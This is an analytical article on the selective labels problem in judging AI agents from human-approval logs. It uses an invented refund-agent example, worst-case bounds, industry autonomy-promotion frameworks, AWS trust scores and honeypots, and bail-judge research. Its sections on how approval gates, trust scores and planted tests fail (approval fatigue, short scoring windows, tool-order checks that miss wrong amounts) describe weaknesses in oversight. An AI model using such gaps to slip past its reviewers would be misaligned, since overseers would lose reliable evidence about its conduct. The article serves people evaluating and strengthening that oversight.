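# The selective labels problem in judging AI agents from human-approved action logs

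## What an approval log records and what it leaves out

The selective labels problem is a gap in data that arises when an earlier human decision determines whether anyone can observe an outcome. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if a loan officer grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants release. Anyone who later uses such records to evaluate a new way of deciding has outcomes only for the cases that the earlier decision-makers approved.

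The records that organisations keep of AI agents have the same gap. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools to edit files, query databases, send messages or move money. Because a mistaken action can do damage at once, many organisations have a person approve some or all of the actions before they run. The log of these approvals doesn't show what would have happened if the actions that the approver stopped or changed had run as the agent proposed them. It is therefore an incomplete track record for a manager who turns to it to decide whether the agent could do without the approver.

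Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses differences between decision-makers to compare human decisions with a model's predictions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls the problem ubiquitous and recalls meeting it as a graduate student advising a microlending company. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that Begg and Greenes described the problem in medicine in 1983 as verification bias. Lenders have long used the term reject inference for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid.

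### The approval queue

In an invented example, a retailer's agent reads customers' complaints and pays refunds. A *proposal* is an action the agent puts forward that nobody has approved yet, such as calling the refund tool to pay £180 on order 5512 because the parcel never arrived. The software pauses the run and places the proposal in a queue, where a member of staff, the *approver*, reviews it. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a similar case, in which a support agent can decide to cancel a customer's order but the run stays paused until a person approves or rejects the cancellation.

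LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a manual page for an agent-building toolkit, describes what happens after each choice an approver can make. If the approver approves, the tool runs with the agent's original arguments. If they edit, the tool runs with their arguments instead, say £40 in place of £180. If they reject, nothing runs, and the agent receives a refusal along with any reason they gave. Edits and rejections are both *interventions*, because the proposal doesn't run as the agent wrote it. After a tool runs, an outcome may follow, perhaps weeks later when an accountant finds that the shop paid twice.

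An *approval log* records proposed actions, the decisions on them, and the outcomes of the actions that ran. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises organisations to record the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation, and to add the reviewer's reasons from the approval application. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two separate entries. The first records whether a tool call was accepted or rejected. Claude Code writes the second when the tool finishes, recording whether it succeeded, how long it took and any error type. A rejected call has no second entry. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, also logs decisions and results separately.

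The success flag in an approval log records whether the tool ran, so a refund to the wrong person can still be logged as a success. Evidence of harm has to come from other sources, such as complaints or an audit. Claude Code also leaves out a tool's arguments unless an administrator turns them on, so a log on default settings can show that someone rejected a shell command without showing the command.

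Some approvals and blocks don't reflect anyone's judgement of the particular proposal. AWS's usual advice is to block an action when no reviewer answers in time. AWS also allows narrow standing grants, which let later actions run without a new review if they match a pattern, and LangChain lets developers write rules that exempt calls from review based on their arguments. The refund example is cleaner than most real logs because a person reads every proposal and the retailer later audits every refund it has paid.

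### Two potential outcomes, one of them in the log

Each proposal has two *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) equal 1 if running the proposal exactly as written would do harm, and 0 if it would not. Let Y(0) be the corresponding value for what happens when the proposal does not run as written. An indicator S holds the approver's decision: S is 1 when the proposal ran as written and 0 when the approver blocked or rewrote it. What the log can contain is then

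recorded outcome = S × Y(1) + (1 − S) × Y(0).

The log records Y(1) only when S is 1. When S is 0, Y(1) is a *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what the proposal would have caused if it had run.

D'Amour uses the same notation for loans, with the coding reversed, and treats the outcome of a refused loan as known and ignorable, since nobody can default on a loan they never got. A blocked refund similarly loses the retailer no money, though a customer with a valid claim might consider the block itself a harm.

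Outcomes are harder to attribute when the approver rewrites an action. Suppose the approver changes a £180 refund to £40 and the £40 refund turns out fine. That result is a value of Y(0) because it came from the human's version, and counting it among the agent's successes would credit the agent with the approver's correction. This mistake is easy to make. After an edit, LangChain's software by default adds a note for the model that the call in its own message is "not the one that executed", but a developer can turn the note off. An analyst who then builds a dataset from the agent's messages alone could pair the agent's £180 with the result of the approver's £40.

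The way a log stores missing values can also mislead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) marks an unseen label as "not a number", which keeps it visibly missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the observed outcome as the true outcome multiplied by the selection indicator, so an unseen outcome becomes zero. This causes no problem in a proof that also tracks the indicator. But in a spreadsheet where the harm column stays at 0 until someone reports a problem, every blocked proposal is recorded as harmless.

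### Three rates from 1,000 proposals

Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 proposals. The approver passes 960 unchanged, rewrites 25 and blocks 15. The audit finds that 6 of the 960 refunds did harm, either because the shop did not owe the money or because the money went to the wrong person.

| Approver's decision | Proposals | S | Y(1), harm if run as written | Y(0), harm if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
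| Passed unchanged | 960 | 1 | 6 harmful, 954 harmless | missing |
| Rewritten | 25 | 0 | missing | result of the approver's version |
| Blocked | 15 | 0 | missing | no refund paid |

The *approval rate* is 960 in 1,000, or 96 per cent. It counts only the approver's decisions and doesn't measure outcomes. A careful approver with a good agent could produce this rate, and so could a tired approver who clicks through nearly everything. AWS expects this kind of rubber-stamping when organisations send every action to review.

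The *observed error rate* is the share of proposals executed as written that turned out harmful. Here it is 6 in 960, or 0.625 per cent. (Dividing the 6 by all 1,000 proposals gives 0.6 per cent, a legitimate figure for the harm that the agent's own versions did while the approver was on duty. It describes the agent and the approver working together.)

A manager who is thinking of removing the approver needs the *standalone error rate*, the share of all 1,000 proposals that would turn out harmful if every one ran as written. Write q for the share of the 40 blocked or rewritten proposals that would have done harm. Then

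standalone error rate = 0.96 × 0.00625 + 0.04 × q = 0.006 + 0.04q.

The log contains every number on the right-hand side except q. More proposals of the same kind would make the other numbers more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about q.

*Learning What to Skip* (2026) proves this sort of impossibility for a different decision, whether a system of several agents can safely skip a step that it has always carried out. The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical logs and differ only in what skipping would have done, so no method that sees only the logs can tell them apart. The refund agent's log is also consistent with two worlds. The 40 proposals that the approver stopped or changed would all have been harmless in one and would all have cost the retailer money in the other. An analyst can still compute worst-case bounds from these two extremes, but needs an assumption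 or new data to choose an estimate between them.

The difficulty arises in only one direction of disagreement, as D'Amour found with the microloans. Where the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, the repayment records showed whether its extra refusals were right. Where it was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment record. An agent without an approver would run all of its own proposals, which is as lenient as a system can be. All 40 interventions are therefore cases where the agent would have been more lenient than the approver, and the log doesn't record what would have happened without them.

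### Why the missing outcomes are not a random sample

If the approver had picked the 40 proposals at random, they would have been harmful about as often as the other 960, and the observed error rate would be a fair estimate of the standalone error rate. But at that rate, 0.625 per cent, the 40 interventions would have prevented a quarter of one harmful refund on average, and a retailer that believed this would have little reason to employ the approver.

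Approvers intervene when they predict a bad Y(1), and the log then lacks Y(1) for that case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) centres its argument on this link. A model trained on the recorded outcomes predicts only how cases turn out among those that a human had already judged a certain way, which is narrower than its builders intended. For the refund agent, the 0.625 per cent is the rate of harm among refunds that an approver had looked at and thought safe. The same paper criticises the standard corrections for selection bias because they assume that every kind of case has a reasonable chance of getting a label, which is false when approvers consistently agree with each other. If nobody on the team ever passes a refund over £500 to a new bank account, the log has no outcomes for such refunds, however long it runs.

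Matching each blocked proposal with similar ones that ran can fill in the missing outcomes only to the extent that the log records what influenced the approver, and often it doesn't. Suppose two proposals are identical in every recorded field, and both would pay £180 for a parcel reported missing. The approver passes one but blocks the other because a colleague in the warehouse told her the customer had signed for the parcel. To an analyst with only the log, the difference between the two decisions looks like chance. D'Amour calls such unrecorded inputs "intangibles" and points out that they prevent an unbiased reconstruction of the unseen outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), on predictive models that support human decisions, likewise holds that selective labels are hardest to handle when features of the cases, recorded or unrecorded, shaped the past decisions.

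The standalone error rate is therefore probably, but not certainly, higher than the observed one. Approvers also step in because of wording, habit or excess caution, and a block may mean only that nobody answered in time. An approver with bad enough judgement could even block mostly good refunds and approve the bad ones. The log cannot show whether this happened, because it does not record how the blocked refunds would have turned out.

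### Single proposals and whole tasks

The question so far has been how often single proposals would fail if each ran as written. An organisation that removes the approver also needs to know how whole tasks would end without one. An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on a task, usually with many steps. Even a perfect estimate of the standalone error rate would not be enough to determine how episodes would end.

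The loan notation assumes, as D'Amour states, that the outcome for one case depends on the decision in that case and not on decisions in others. This is often reasonable for separate borrowers, but it fails within an episode because each step starts from where the last one ended. Suppose the agent proposes to refund a whole order for £300 and the approver cuts this to £40 for the one broken item. The agent's next proposal, to close the complaint, is harmless, and the log records it as a success. Without the approver, the agent would have reached that step with £300 already paid out. Or it might have checked the order again, noticed the error and reversed the payment, and the task would have ended well despite a bad proposal.

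Interventions also change what the agent does next. When an approver rejects a call, LangChain's software passes the stated reason back to the model, and after an edit it sends a default note with an instruction not to issue the original call again. Some of the 960 proposals that ran as written may have come from an agent the approver had just corrected. These proposals count towards the observed error rate, but an agent working without an approver might never have made them.

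A sequence of actions can also cause harm when each step looks acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes that approving actions one at a time cannot detect this, and that reviewers can find it in a full log only by reconstructing the sequence. For example, two partial refunds on the same order, each within the rules, could together exceed what the customer paid.

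Some experimental evidence suggests that the two questions can have different answers. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) notes that interaction logs show only the action taken. To get the missing outcomes, it branched the agent's environment, forced each permitted intervention in turn and scored what followed. A model trained on these scores chose single actions better in offline tests than one trained with a comparable regression method. But when the first model intervened continuously through whole tasks, the benchmark score fell. The score improved only with a stopping rule that returned control to the agent after three repeated choices. A trained model, rather than a person, chose the interventions, and the result comes from one benchmark.

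## A rule that promotes agents at 95 per cent approval

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) makes a high approval rate one of the conditions for letting an AI agent act before anyone reviews the action. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for computer security, published the framework in February as an open specification that any organisation can adopt. The alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released that June, keeps the framework's four levels of autonomy.

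The levels are named after job titles. An Intern agent can only read data and report on it. A Junior agent can propose actions, but a person must approve each one before it runs. A Senior agent acts within limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal agent runs a whole domain and passes only unusual cases to a person. The retailer's refund agent is a Junior, and the alliance lists automated refunds, within limits, among the jobs suited to a Senior.

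An agent becomes eligible for promotion from Junior to Senior after at least four weeks at its level with an acceptance rate above 95 per cent. The refund agent's 96 per cent would qualify, and its rate rises to 98.5 per cent if rewritten proposals also count as accepted. *Earned, Not Configured*, a blog post by the practitioner shyanming, has a similar promotion rule but counts only unedited acceptances. That seems the better choice, because an edit shows that the approver disagreed with what the agent wrote. The alliance's table of promotion criteria appears to describe the same threshold as more than 95 per cent "accuracy", but acceptance and accuracy are the same only if approvers are always right.

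### The other gates and the healthcare team

An agent must pass five gates, and acceptance is part of the first. Before an agent becomes a Senior, its owners must also show that it is available more than 99.5 per cent of the time and brings measurable business value. It needs a vulnerability assessment, a penetration test and a configuration audit, and it must have had no critical incidents at its current level. The technical owner, the business owner and the security team must all sign off. RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), a vendor's summary of the framework, adds that a critical incident sends an agent back to Intern and that changing the underlying model restarts the evaluation. This restart is sensible because a manager may learn little about a new model from approvals of an old model's proposals.

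The security gate supplies evidence that an approval log can't, because testers can present the agent with situations that never came up in the four weeks. But the framework requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, only before promotion to Principal. The penetration test for a Senior may check for some of the same problems. A Junior's clean record at the incident gate is partly due to its approver, who is most likely to stop the proposals most likely to cause a critical incident.

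The Cloud Security Alliance illustrates the scheme with a healthcare IT operations team that had a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many permissions. The team gave its new agent read-only access for two weeks and reviewed everything it produced. It then let the agent propose fixes, with a person approving each one, and for four weeks tracked the quality of the recommendations, review effort and the number of incidents. People approved more than 95 per cent of the recommendations without modification. The alliance credits the exercise with clear ownership of the agent, auditable logs and faster work. These are useful benefits, but the account gives no figures for how the approved fixes turned out or what the rejected ones would have done, and it ends before the agent acts alone.

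### How far the missing outcomes could move the error rate

A manager at the retailer can work out exactly how much the 40 interventions leave open. The refund agent's standalone error rate is 0.6 + 4q per cent, where q is the unknown share of the blocked or rewritten proposals that would have done harm. Setting q to 0 counts only the harm from proposals that ran as written, and setting it to 1 adds every intervention. These two extremes are the *worst-case bounds* on the standalone error rate:

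lower bound = P(Y(1) = 1 and S = 1)

upper bound = P(Y(1) = 1 and S = 1) + P(S = 0)

For the refund agent, the lower bound is 0.6 per cent (6 in 1,000) and the upper bound is 4.6 per cent (46 in 1,000). The observed error rate of 0.625 per cent is almost at the bottom of this range. These bounds apply only to single proposals, and whole tasks require separate bounds because one intervention can change every later step.

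Economists often call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who published the argument in 1989. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, restate it for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. They show that on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the bounds equals the share of cases whose outcome is missing. They use the example of a May 2024 election poll in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached responded. Without an assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

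An approval log does well by that standard. An acceptance rate above 95 per cent keeps the bounds less than 5 percentage points apart, provided that accepted actions run unedited and someone audits them. This is a point in the alliance's favour. But an uncertainty of 4 points would barely matter to a pollster measuring something near 50 per cent. The retailer is measuring an error rate it hopes is well under 1 per cent, and the same uncertainty means that the standalone error rate could be more than seven times the observed one.

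The log may also contain no outcomes for a particular type of action, which the total would not show. Suppose 10 of the 40 interventions were refunds of over £500 to new bank accounts, and the approver stopped every one the agent proposed. For that type, the bounds run from 0 to 100 per cent. For the other 990 proposals, they run from 6 in 990 to 36 in 990, or about 0.6 to 3.6 per cent. The framework lets a Senior agent carry out approved types of action, so the retailer could promote the agent for ordinary refunds and still require human approval for large refunds to new accounts. The agent's overall acceptance rate would not show that these refunds should be treated separately.

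### Why a longer trial does not help

If the retailer extended the trial to 100,000 proposals and the approver kept behaving the same way, about 600 harmful refunds would go through and about 4,000 proposals would be blocked or rewritten. The bounds would still be 0.6 and 4.6 per cent.

More proposals make each bound more precise. With 1,000 proposals, the usual 95 per cent margin of sampling error around the upper bound is about 1.3 percentage points either way. With 100,000 it is about 0.13. (Both figures treat the proposals as independent, which understates the error when many come from the same task.) The 4-point gap between the bounds remains because it comes from missing outcomes, and the extra proposals have missing outcomes too. Dominitz and Manski call this an identification problem, meaning one that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and they see only two remedies, collecting a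 different kind of data or making assumptions.

Once the refund agent is promoted to Senior, its refunds go out as written and people hear about them afterwards, so the retailer starts to see the outcomes that were missing. But to get this data, it has to take the risk it wanted to estimate first. The framework requires eight weeks at this level with no critical incidents before an agent can become a Principal. Those eight weeks are better evidence about the agent than another eight weeks of approvals would be, although someone still has to notice the harm, and a quick reaction to a notification can change the outcome.

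For refunds, it may be easier to go back over the 40 interventions and check whether the shop owed the money. Suppose an investigator finds that 22 of the refunds would have been wrong and 10 would have been right, and can't settle the other 8. Then q lies between 22 in 40 and 30 in 40, and the standalone error rate lies between 2.8 and 3.6 per cent. This works because a delivery record can show that a refund was unjustified even though nobody paid it. It is much harder to work out afterwards what a blocked change to a live database would have done.

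### What assumptions buy

An intervention was warranted if the proposal would have done harm, so each assumption about the 40 interventions is a claim about q.

| Assumption about the 40 interventions | q | Standalone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 4.6% |
| At least as risky as the approved proposals | 0.00625 to 1 | 0.625 to 4.6% |
| At least as risky, and by no more than 30 percentage points | 0.00625 to 0.30625 | 0.625 to 1.825% |
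| Half were warranted | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Exactly as risky as the approved proposals | 0.00625 | 0.625% |

The assumption in the second row is the easiest to believe because it requires only that the approver does no worse than someone picking proposals at random. It raises the lower bound by 0.025 percentage points but leaves the upper bound, which is what worries a manager, unchanged. The assumption therefore does almost nothing to make promotion look safer.

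The last row is the *missing at random* assumption in its simplest form, and it makes the observed error rate correct. Dominitz and Manski regard this as the standard way of claiming more certainty than the data allow. Economists came to distrust the assumption in studies of wages. People take a job only if it pays more than some minimum, so the wages researchers observe aren't typical of the wages everyone could earn. An approver who passes refunds only when they look safe enough produces the same kind of sample. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more background information. Manski replies that this may be true in a particular case but has no general foundation, and that adding a variable can even make a correct assumption false. So the retailer can't assume that logging more fields will solve the problem. Training a model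 on the 960 refunds that ran and using it to fill in the other 40 won't solve it either, because the filled-in values depend on an assumption about how the two groups compare.

Dominitz and Manski prefer assumptions like the one in the third row, which limits how different the two groups can be and cuts the upper bound by more than half. That bound then depends on the 30-point limit, which is invented here. For polls, they suggest basing such limits on follow-up studies of people who did not respond, combined with the eventual election results. For an approval log, the investigator's check of old refunds would serve the same purpose.

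Working backwards from the decision can be more useful. If the retailer will tolerate harm from at most 1 refund in 100, then q can be no higher than 0.1, which means promotion is acceptable only if no more than 4 of the 40 interventions were warranted. Someone who knows the approver may have a fairly firm opinion about whether that is true.

When no such opinion is available, managers can reasonably make different choices from the same range. Suppose that a harmful refund costs £180, each review takes £5 of staff time, and the approver's own versions do no harm. This example ignores the annoyance that needless blocks cause customers. With an approver, the retailer's cost per proposal is £6.08, made up of £1.08 in harmful refunds and £5 for review. Without one, the cost is between £1.08 and £8.28. Dominitz and Manski describe two rules for choosing. Under maximin, the manager picks the option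 with the better worst case, and so keeps the approver, because £6.08 is less than £8.28. Under minimax regret, the manager picks the option that could waste less money. Keeping the approver wastes £5 per proposal if every intervention was needless, while removing her wastes £2.20 if every one was warranted, so the manager removes her.

### Bounds on losses

A harm rate has an upper limit, which it reaches if every intervention was warranted, but financial losses have no such limit. The alliance also suggests preparing purchase orders as a job for a Junior agent. Suppose that a purchasing agent also makes 1,000 proposals, of which 960 run as written and 40 do not. An audit finds that the orders that ran lost the company $12,000, or $12 per proposal. If nothing limits the loss from a single order, the average loss without an approver has no upper bound, because any one of the 40 could have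 lost any amount.

A cap on the loss per action sets the missing maximum. If no order can lose more than $50,000, the 40 interventions could have lost at most $2 million. Spread over all 1,000 proposals, that is 0.04 × $50,000, or $2,000 per proposal. The average loss without an approver is then between $12 and $2,012, which is a very wide range for an agent with a 96 per cent approval rate. With a cap of $500, the same 40 interventions could add at most $20 per proposal, so an agent with a lower approval rate and a smaller cap could be much safer.

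The framework does require such caps, covering the impact of each transaction, cumulative impact and knock-on effects. For the purchasing agent, these caps may do more to justify promotion than the acceptance rate does. But they have to apply to the loss, and software usually limits something easier to measure, such as the value of an order. For example, a $2,000 order for the wrong part could stop a production line for a day.

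### The approver's decision as a label

These calculations have so far left out a good argument for approval rates. An approver who blocks a refund has usually looked at it and judged it wrong. That judgement is evidence about what the refund would have done, and if approvers are accurate, it can stand in for the outcome that a blocked proposal never has. People who build datasets for training and testing AI systems routinely rely on such judgements. In some work, such as drafting replies to customers, an experienced person's opinion may also be a better measure of quality than anything that happens later.

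The argument is sound, but it implies a higher error rate than a manager might expect. If all 40 interventions were warranted, then q is 1 and the standalone error rate is 4.6 per cent, the top of the worst-case range. A manager who trusts the approver's judgement enough to rely on the approval rate should also believe that the agent, acting alone, would do harm about once in every 22 refunds. More generally, a 95 per cent threshold allows an agent to act alone even when a perfectly accurate approver would have stopped nearly 1 in 20 of its proposals. That rate may be tolerable for drafting product descriptions, but hardly for deleting customer accounts.

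When approvers miss bad proposals, the agent's approval rate goes up. Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of its proposals wrong and approvers never stop a good one. An approver with a *catch rate* of 90 per cent stops 90 per cent of the bad proposals, so she intervenes in 9 per cent of cases. The acceptance rate is 91 per cent, and the agent stays a Junior. A tired colleague with a catch rate of 30 per cent intervenes in only 3 per cent of cases, and the same agent meets the acceptance threshold for promotion with 97 per cent. The alliance names approval fatigue as a risk at this level, but fatigue makes an agent more likely to meet the alliance's threshold. The incident gate might still stop the promotion, because 7 per cent of the agent's proposals are bad ones that the tired approver lets through, but only if some of the resulting harm is critical and somebody traces it to the agent.

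An audit gives partial protection. The refund audit found 6 harmful refunds that the approver had passed. Even if all 40 of her interventions were warranted, she caught 40 of 46 bad proposals, so her catch rate was at most 87 per cent. If only 4 were warranted, she caught 4 of 10, or 40 per cent. Measuring her actual catch rate takes a separate test, such as showing her proposals already known to be bad.

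Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, makes the approver's judgement part of a proposed technical standard. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's record for the first version shows no publication stream. Each agent gets five scores between 0 and 1, covering how well its stated confidence matches what happens, whether it asks for help at the right moments, whether it reaches its goals, how often it has to undo its own actions, and whether it adapts after a refusal.

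The score for asking for help depends on what a person decides after the agent stops to ask. If the person ends the session, the agent gets a strongly positive mark because, according to the draft, it escalated a decision that "would have caused harm". Nobody observed that harm, since the person's decision prevented the outcome, so the score uses the decision in place of the outcome. An approval in under 30 seconds counts slightly against the agent by default, as a sign that the question was trivial, though a hurried approver would produce the same record. The confidence score has a similar gap, since it compares the agent's stated confidence with whether the policy software, another gate, permitted the action, and doesn't measure how the action turned out.

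Sato's safeguards are stricter than the alliance's in some respects. An agent needs at least 20 sessions behind every score and no strongly negative mark in the past 30 days before the system can recommend more authority. Scores drift back towards a neutral starting value when an agent is inactive. A person must approve every increase, and operators can't switch this requirement off. But the summary that person sees already counts some prevented actions as prevented harms. In the draft's worked example, an agent earns a recommendation after 30 sessions partly because it escalated a decision to a person, who terminated it and later confirmed that this was right. A second look is better than relying on one click, but the person is still judging an action that never ran.

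### Rejections and planted tests in AWS's trust score

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that uses rejections differently and adds evidence that doesn't depend on the approver. The design scores an agent from 0 to 100 over a window of its latest 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25 per cent of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20 per cent each, and efficiency 15 per cent. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, with read-only access. It can reach the top tier, where people review its actions only afterwards, if its score stays at 96 or higher, 5 points above that tier's floor, for the whole window. If its safety score falls below a separate floor, the agent loses permissions immediately.

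The rejection rate caps the safety part of the score, so if operators reject 30 per cent of proposed actions, safety can be no higher than 70. This corrects the mistake of treating a blocked action as though it had done no harm. Because a blocked action has no outcome to observe, counting each rejection against the agent is, in effect, the cautious way to read the operator's judgement.

At the weights AWS gives, though, the correction is small. The refund agent's 40 interventions would limit its safety score to 96 if rewrites count as rejections, which would take less than 1 point off the total. An agent whose operators reject 15 per cent of its proposals could have a safety score of 85 and, with full marks on everything else, a total of 97. That is enough for the top tier unless the safety floor, for which AWS gives no figure, is above 85 or the rejections also lower another part of the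 score. Tired approvers are a problem here too, because an approver who rejects nothing puts no limit on the safety score.

A window of 50 actions is also too short to reveal rare mistakes reliably. An agent that gets 1 action in 100 wrong will complete 50 actions without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time.

More importantly, AWS adds a small number of synthetic cases, which it calls honeypots, to the agent's live traffic. The designers know in advance what the agent should do in each one, so the result doesn't depend on an approver's opinion or on an outcome that blocking the action might prevent. The system checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones. AWS also runs adversarial tests whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, and a single unauthorised tool call stops the release.

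Planted cases are the different kind of data that Dominitz and Manski call for, but they only show how the agent behaves on cases its designers thought of. If the agent passed 300 of them without a failure, the retailer could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar cases was below 1 per cent. The 40 refunds that worried the approver, however, might be nothing like them. The check that AWS describes could also miss the most common kind of mistake a refund agent makes, paying the wrong amount. An agent that pays £180 instead of £40 would still pass, because it has called the right tool in the right order.

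## Bail judges: comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

An organisation with several approvers has a further source of evidence, because some approvers are more lenient than others. A lenient approver passes some refunds that a strict colleague would have stopped, and the log shows how those refunds turned out. Researchers have used the same kind of difference to study bail judges. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Release is like approving a proposal and jail is like blocking it, because the court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial.

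### Release decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would miss a required court date, the only risk that bail judges are supposed to consider under New York law. Its main inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. Judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date.

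The algorithm and the judges disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. For the riskiest 1 per cent, the algorithm predicted a 62.6 per cent chance of missing court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court.

The judges may have misjudged how risky these people were, or they may have thought jail so harmful that they reserved it for even riskier defendants. One judge's record can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't show how risky the judge thought each defendant was. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges with each other. A defendant's judge depends on who is working in the courtroom that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse and month see similar people. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. Compared with that group, the release rate was 6.6 percentage points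 lower for the next fifth and 22.3 points lower for the strictest fifth.

If stricter judges simply set a lower bar for jail, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. For the second most lenient fifth of judges, the extra people jailed could all have come from the 12 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third did.

### Contraction, step by step

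*The Selective Labels Problem* gives the name *contraction* to a method for testing an algorithm against stricter judges without guessing any missing outcome. The analyst starts with the people a lenient judge released and shrinks that group:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Keep the defendants whom the judge released, since the records show what they did.
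3. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest, one by one, until the share of the judge's cases still on release matches a stricter judge's release rate.
5. Count the failures among those who remain and divide by all of the lenient judge's cases.

The analyst then compares this figure with the stricter judge's own failure rate, also as a share of all cases. The method works because it only changes decisions from release to jail, and the outcome of that change is known, since a jailed person can't miss court.

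Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison with judges grouped into fifths by leniency. The second most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6 per cent of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth, and missed court dates were 9.9 per cent lower. With the same number of extra jailings, the algorithm would have cut missed court dates by 20.1 per cent, or it could have matched the judges' 9.9 per cent reduction by jailing an extra 2.8 per cent of defendants. Across all four stricter fifths, the algorithm needed a little under half as many extra jailings as the judges to achieve the same reduction.

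Cases must reach judges as if at random, because otherwise the lenient judge may have had lower-risk defendants. The lenient judge must also release a larger share of defendants than the algorithm would, and must have decided enough cases to give a reliable estimate. Finally, the most lenient judges must not be unusually good at spotting signs of risk that the data omit, such as a defendant's manner. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' skill.

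To test whether the most lenient fifth of judges had special insight, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants those judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for defendants released by stricter judges. Special insight would have made the predictions too low, but they were close to the actual rates for all four stricter groups and across the whole range of risk. This is good evidence that contraction was accurate in New York, though a retailer would have to repeat the check on its own approvers.

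### Testing an automatic gate on refunds

The retailer could use contraction to test an automatic *gate*, software that scores each proposed refund and decides whether it runs. Suppose its most lenient approver reviewed 1,000 proposals and passed 960 as written, 12 of which did harm. A stricter colleague passes 90 per cent, and 0.9 per cent of all the proposals she reviews lead to harm. To match her approval rate, the analyst removes the 60 approved refunds that the software scores as riskiest. If 5 of the 12 harmful refunds are among those 60, 7 remain, or 0.7 per cent of the 1,000 proposals. The software looks better than the colleague, but a gap of 2 refunds in 1,000 could easily be luck.

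However, this result measures two checks in a row, the lenient approver followed by the software. It describes the software alone only if the software would also have refused the 40 proposals that the approver refused. Suppose it would have passed 15 of them. To keep its approval rate at 90 per cent, it would then have to refuse 75 of the other 960 instead of 60, which might leave 6 known harmful refunds among those it passes. The outcomes of the 15 are unknown, so the software's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1 per cent, either lower or higher than the colleague's 0.9 per cent. Before trusting a contraction result, the retailer should run the software on the refused proposals and count how many it would pass.

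Contraction can't test removing the gate, because that would mean approving 100 per cent of proposals, and the lenient approver approved only 96 per cent.

Kleinberg and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they simulated an algorithm that made every release decision, because it would release some people whom judges had jailed. They estimated those people's outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges had released. At the judges' release rate, the algorithm cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent. With missed court dates held constant, it jailed 42 per cent fewer people. Under the harshest possible assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court, the reduction in missed court dates would still have been 58.3 per cent as large.

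That robustness doesn't carry over to an agent acting alone. Most of the algorithm's gain came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and the records show how those people behaved. The only effect of removing an approver is that actions the approver would have refused go ahead, and the logs contain no outcomes for refused actions.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) tests whether judges treat equally risky white and Black defendants differently. The test requires an estimate of how many defendants of each race would fail to appear or be rearrested if judges released everyone, which is the same kind of number the retailer needed.

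Arnold and colleagues begin with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly every defendant. If she received cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be almost the same as the rate if every defendant were released. No such judge sat in New York, so they estimated what her misconduct rate would have been. For each of 268 judges, covering 595,186 cases, they plotted the release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates. They fitted a line or curve through the points and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100 per cent.

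| Method | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear fit, which follows the most lenient judges more closely | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Worst-case bounds from the overall averages | 20.4 to 43.7% | 23.1 to 53.6% |

The three fits agree to within about 4 points, while the worst-case bounds are 23 and 30 points wide. The narrower figures are credible partly because some judges, after adjustment for court and time, released more than 90 per cent of defendants, so the fitted lines need only a short extrapolation to reach a release rate of 100 per cent.

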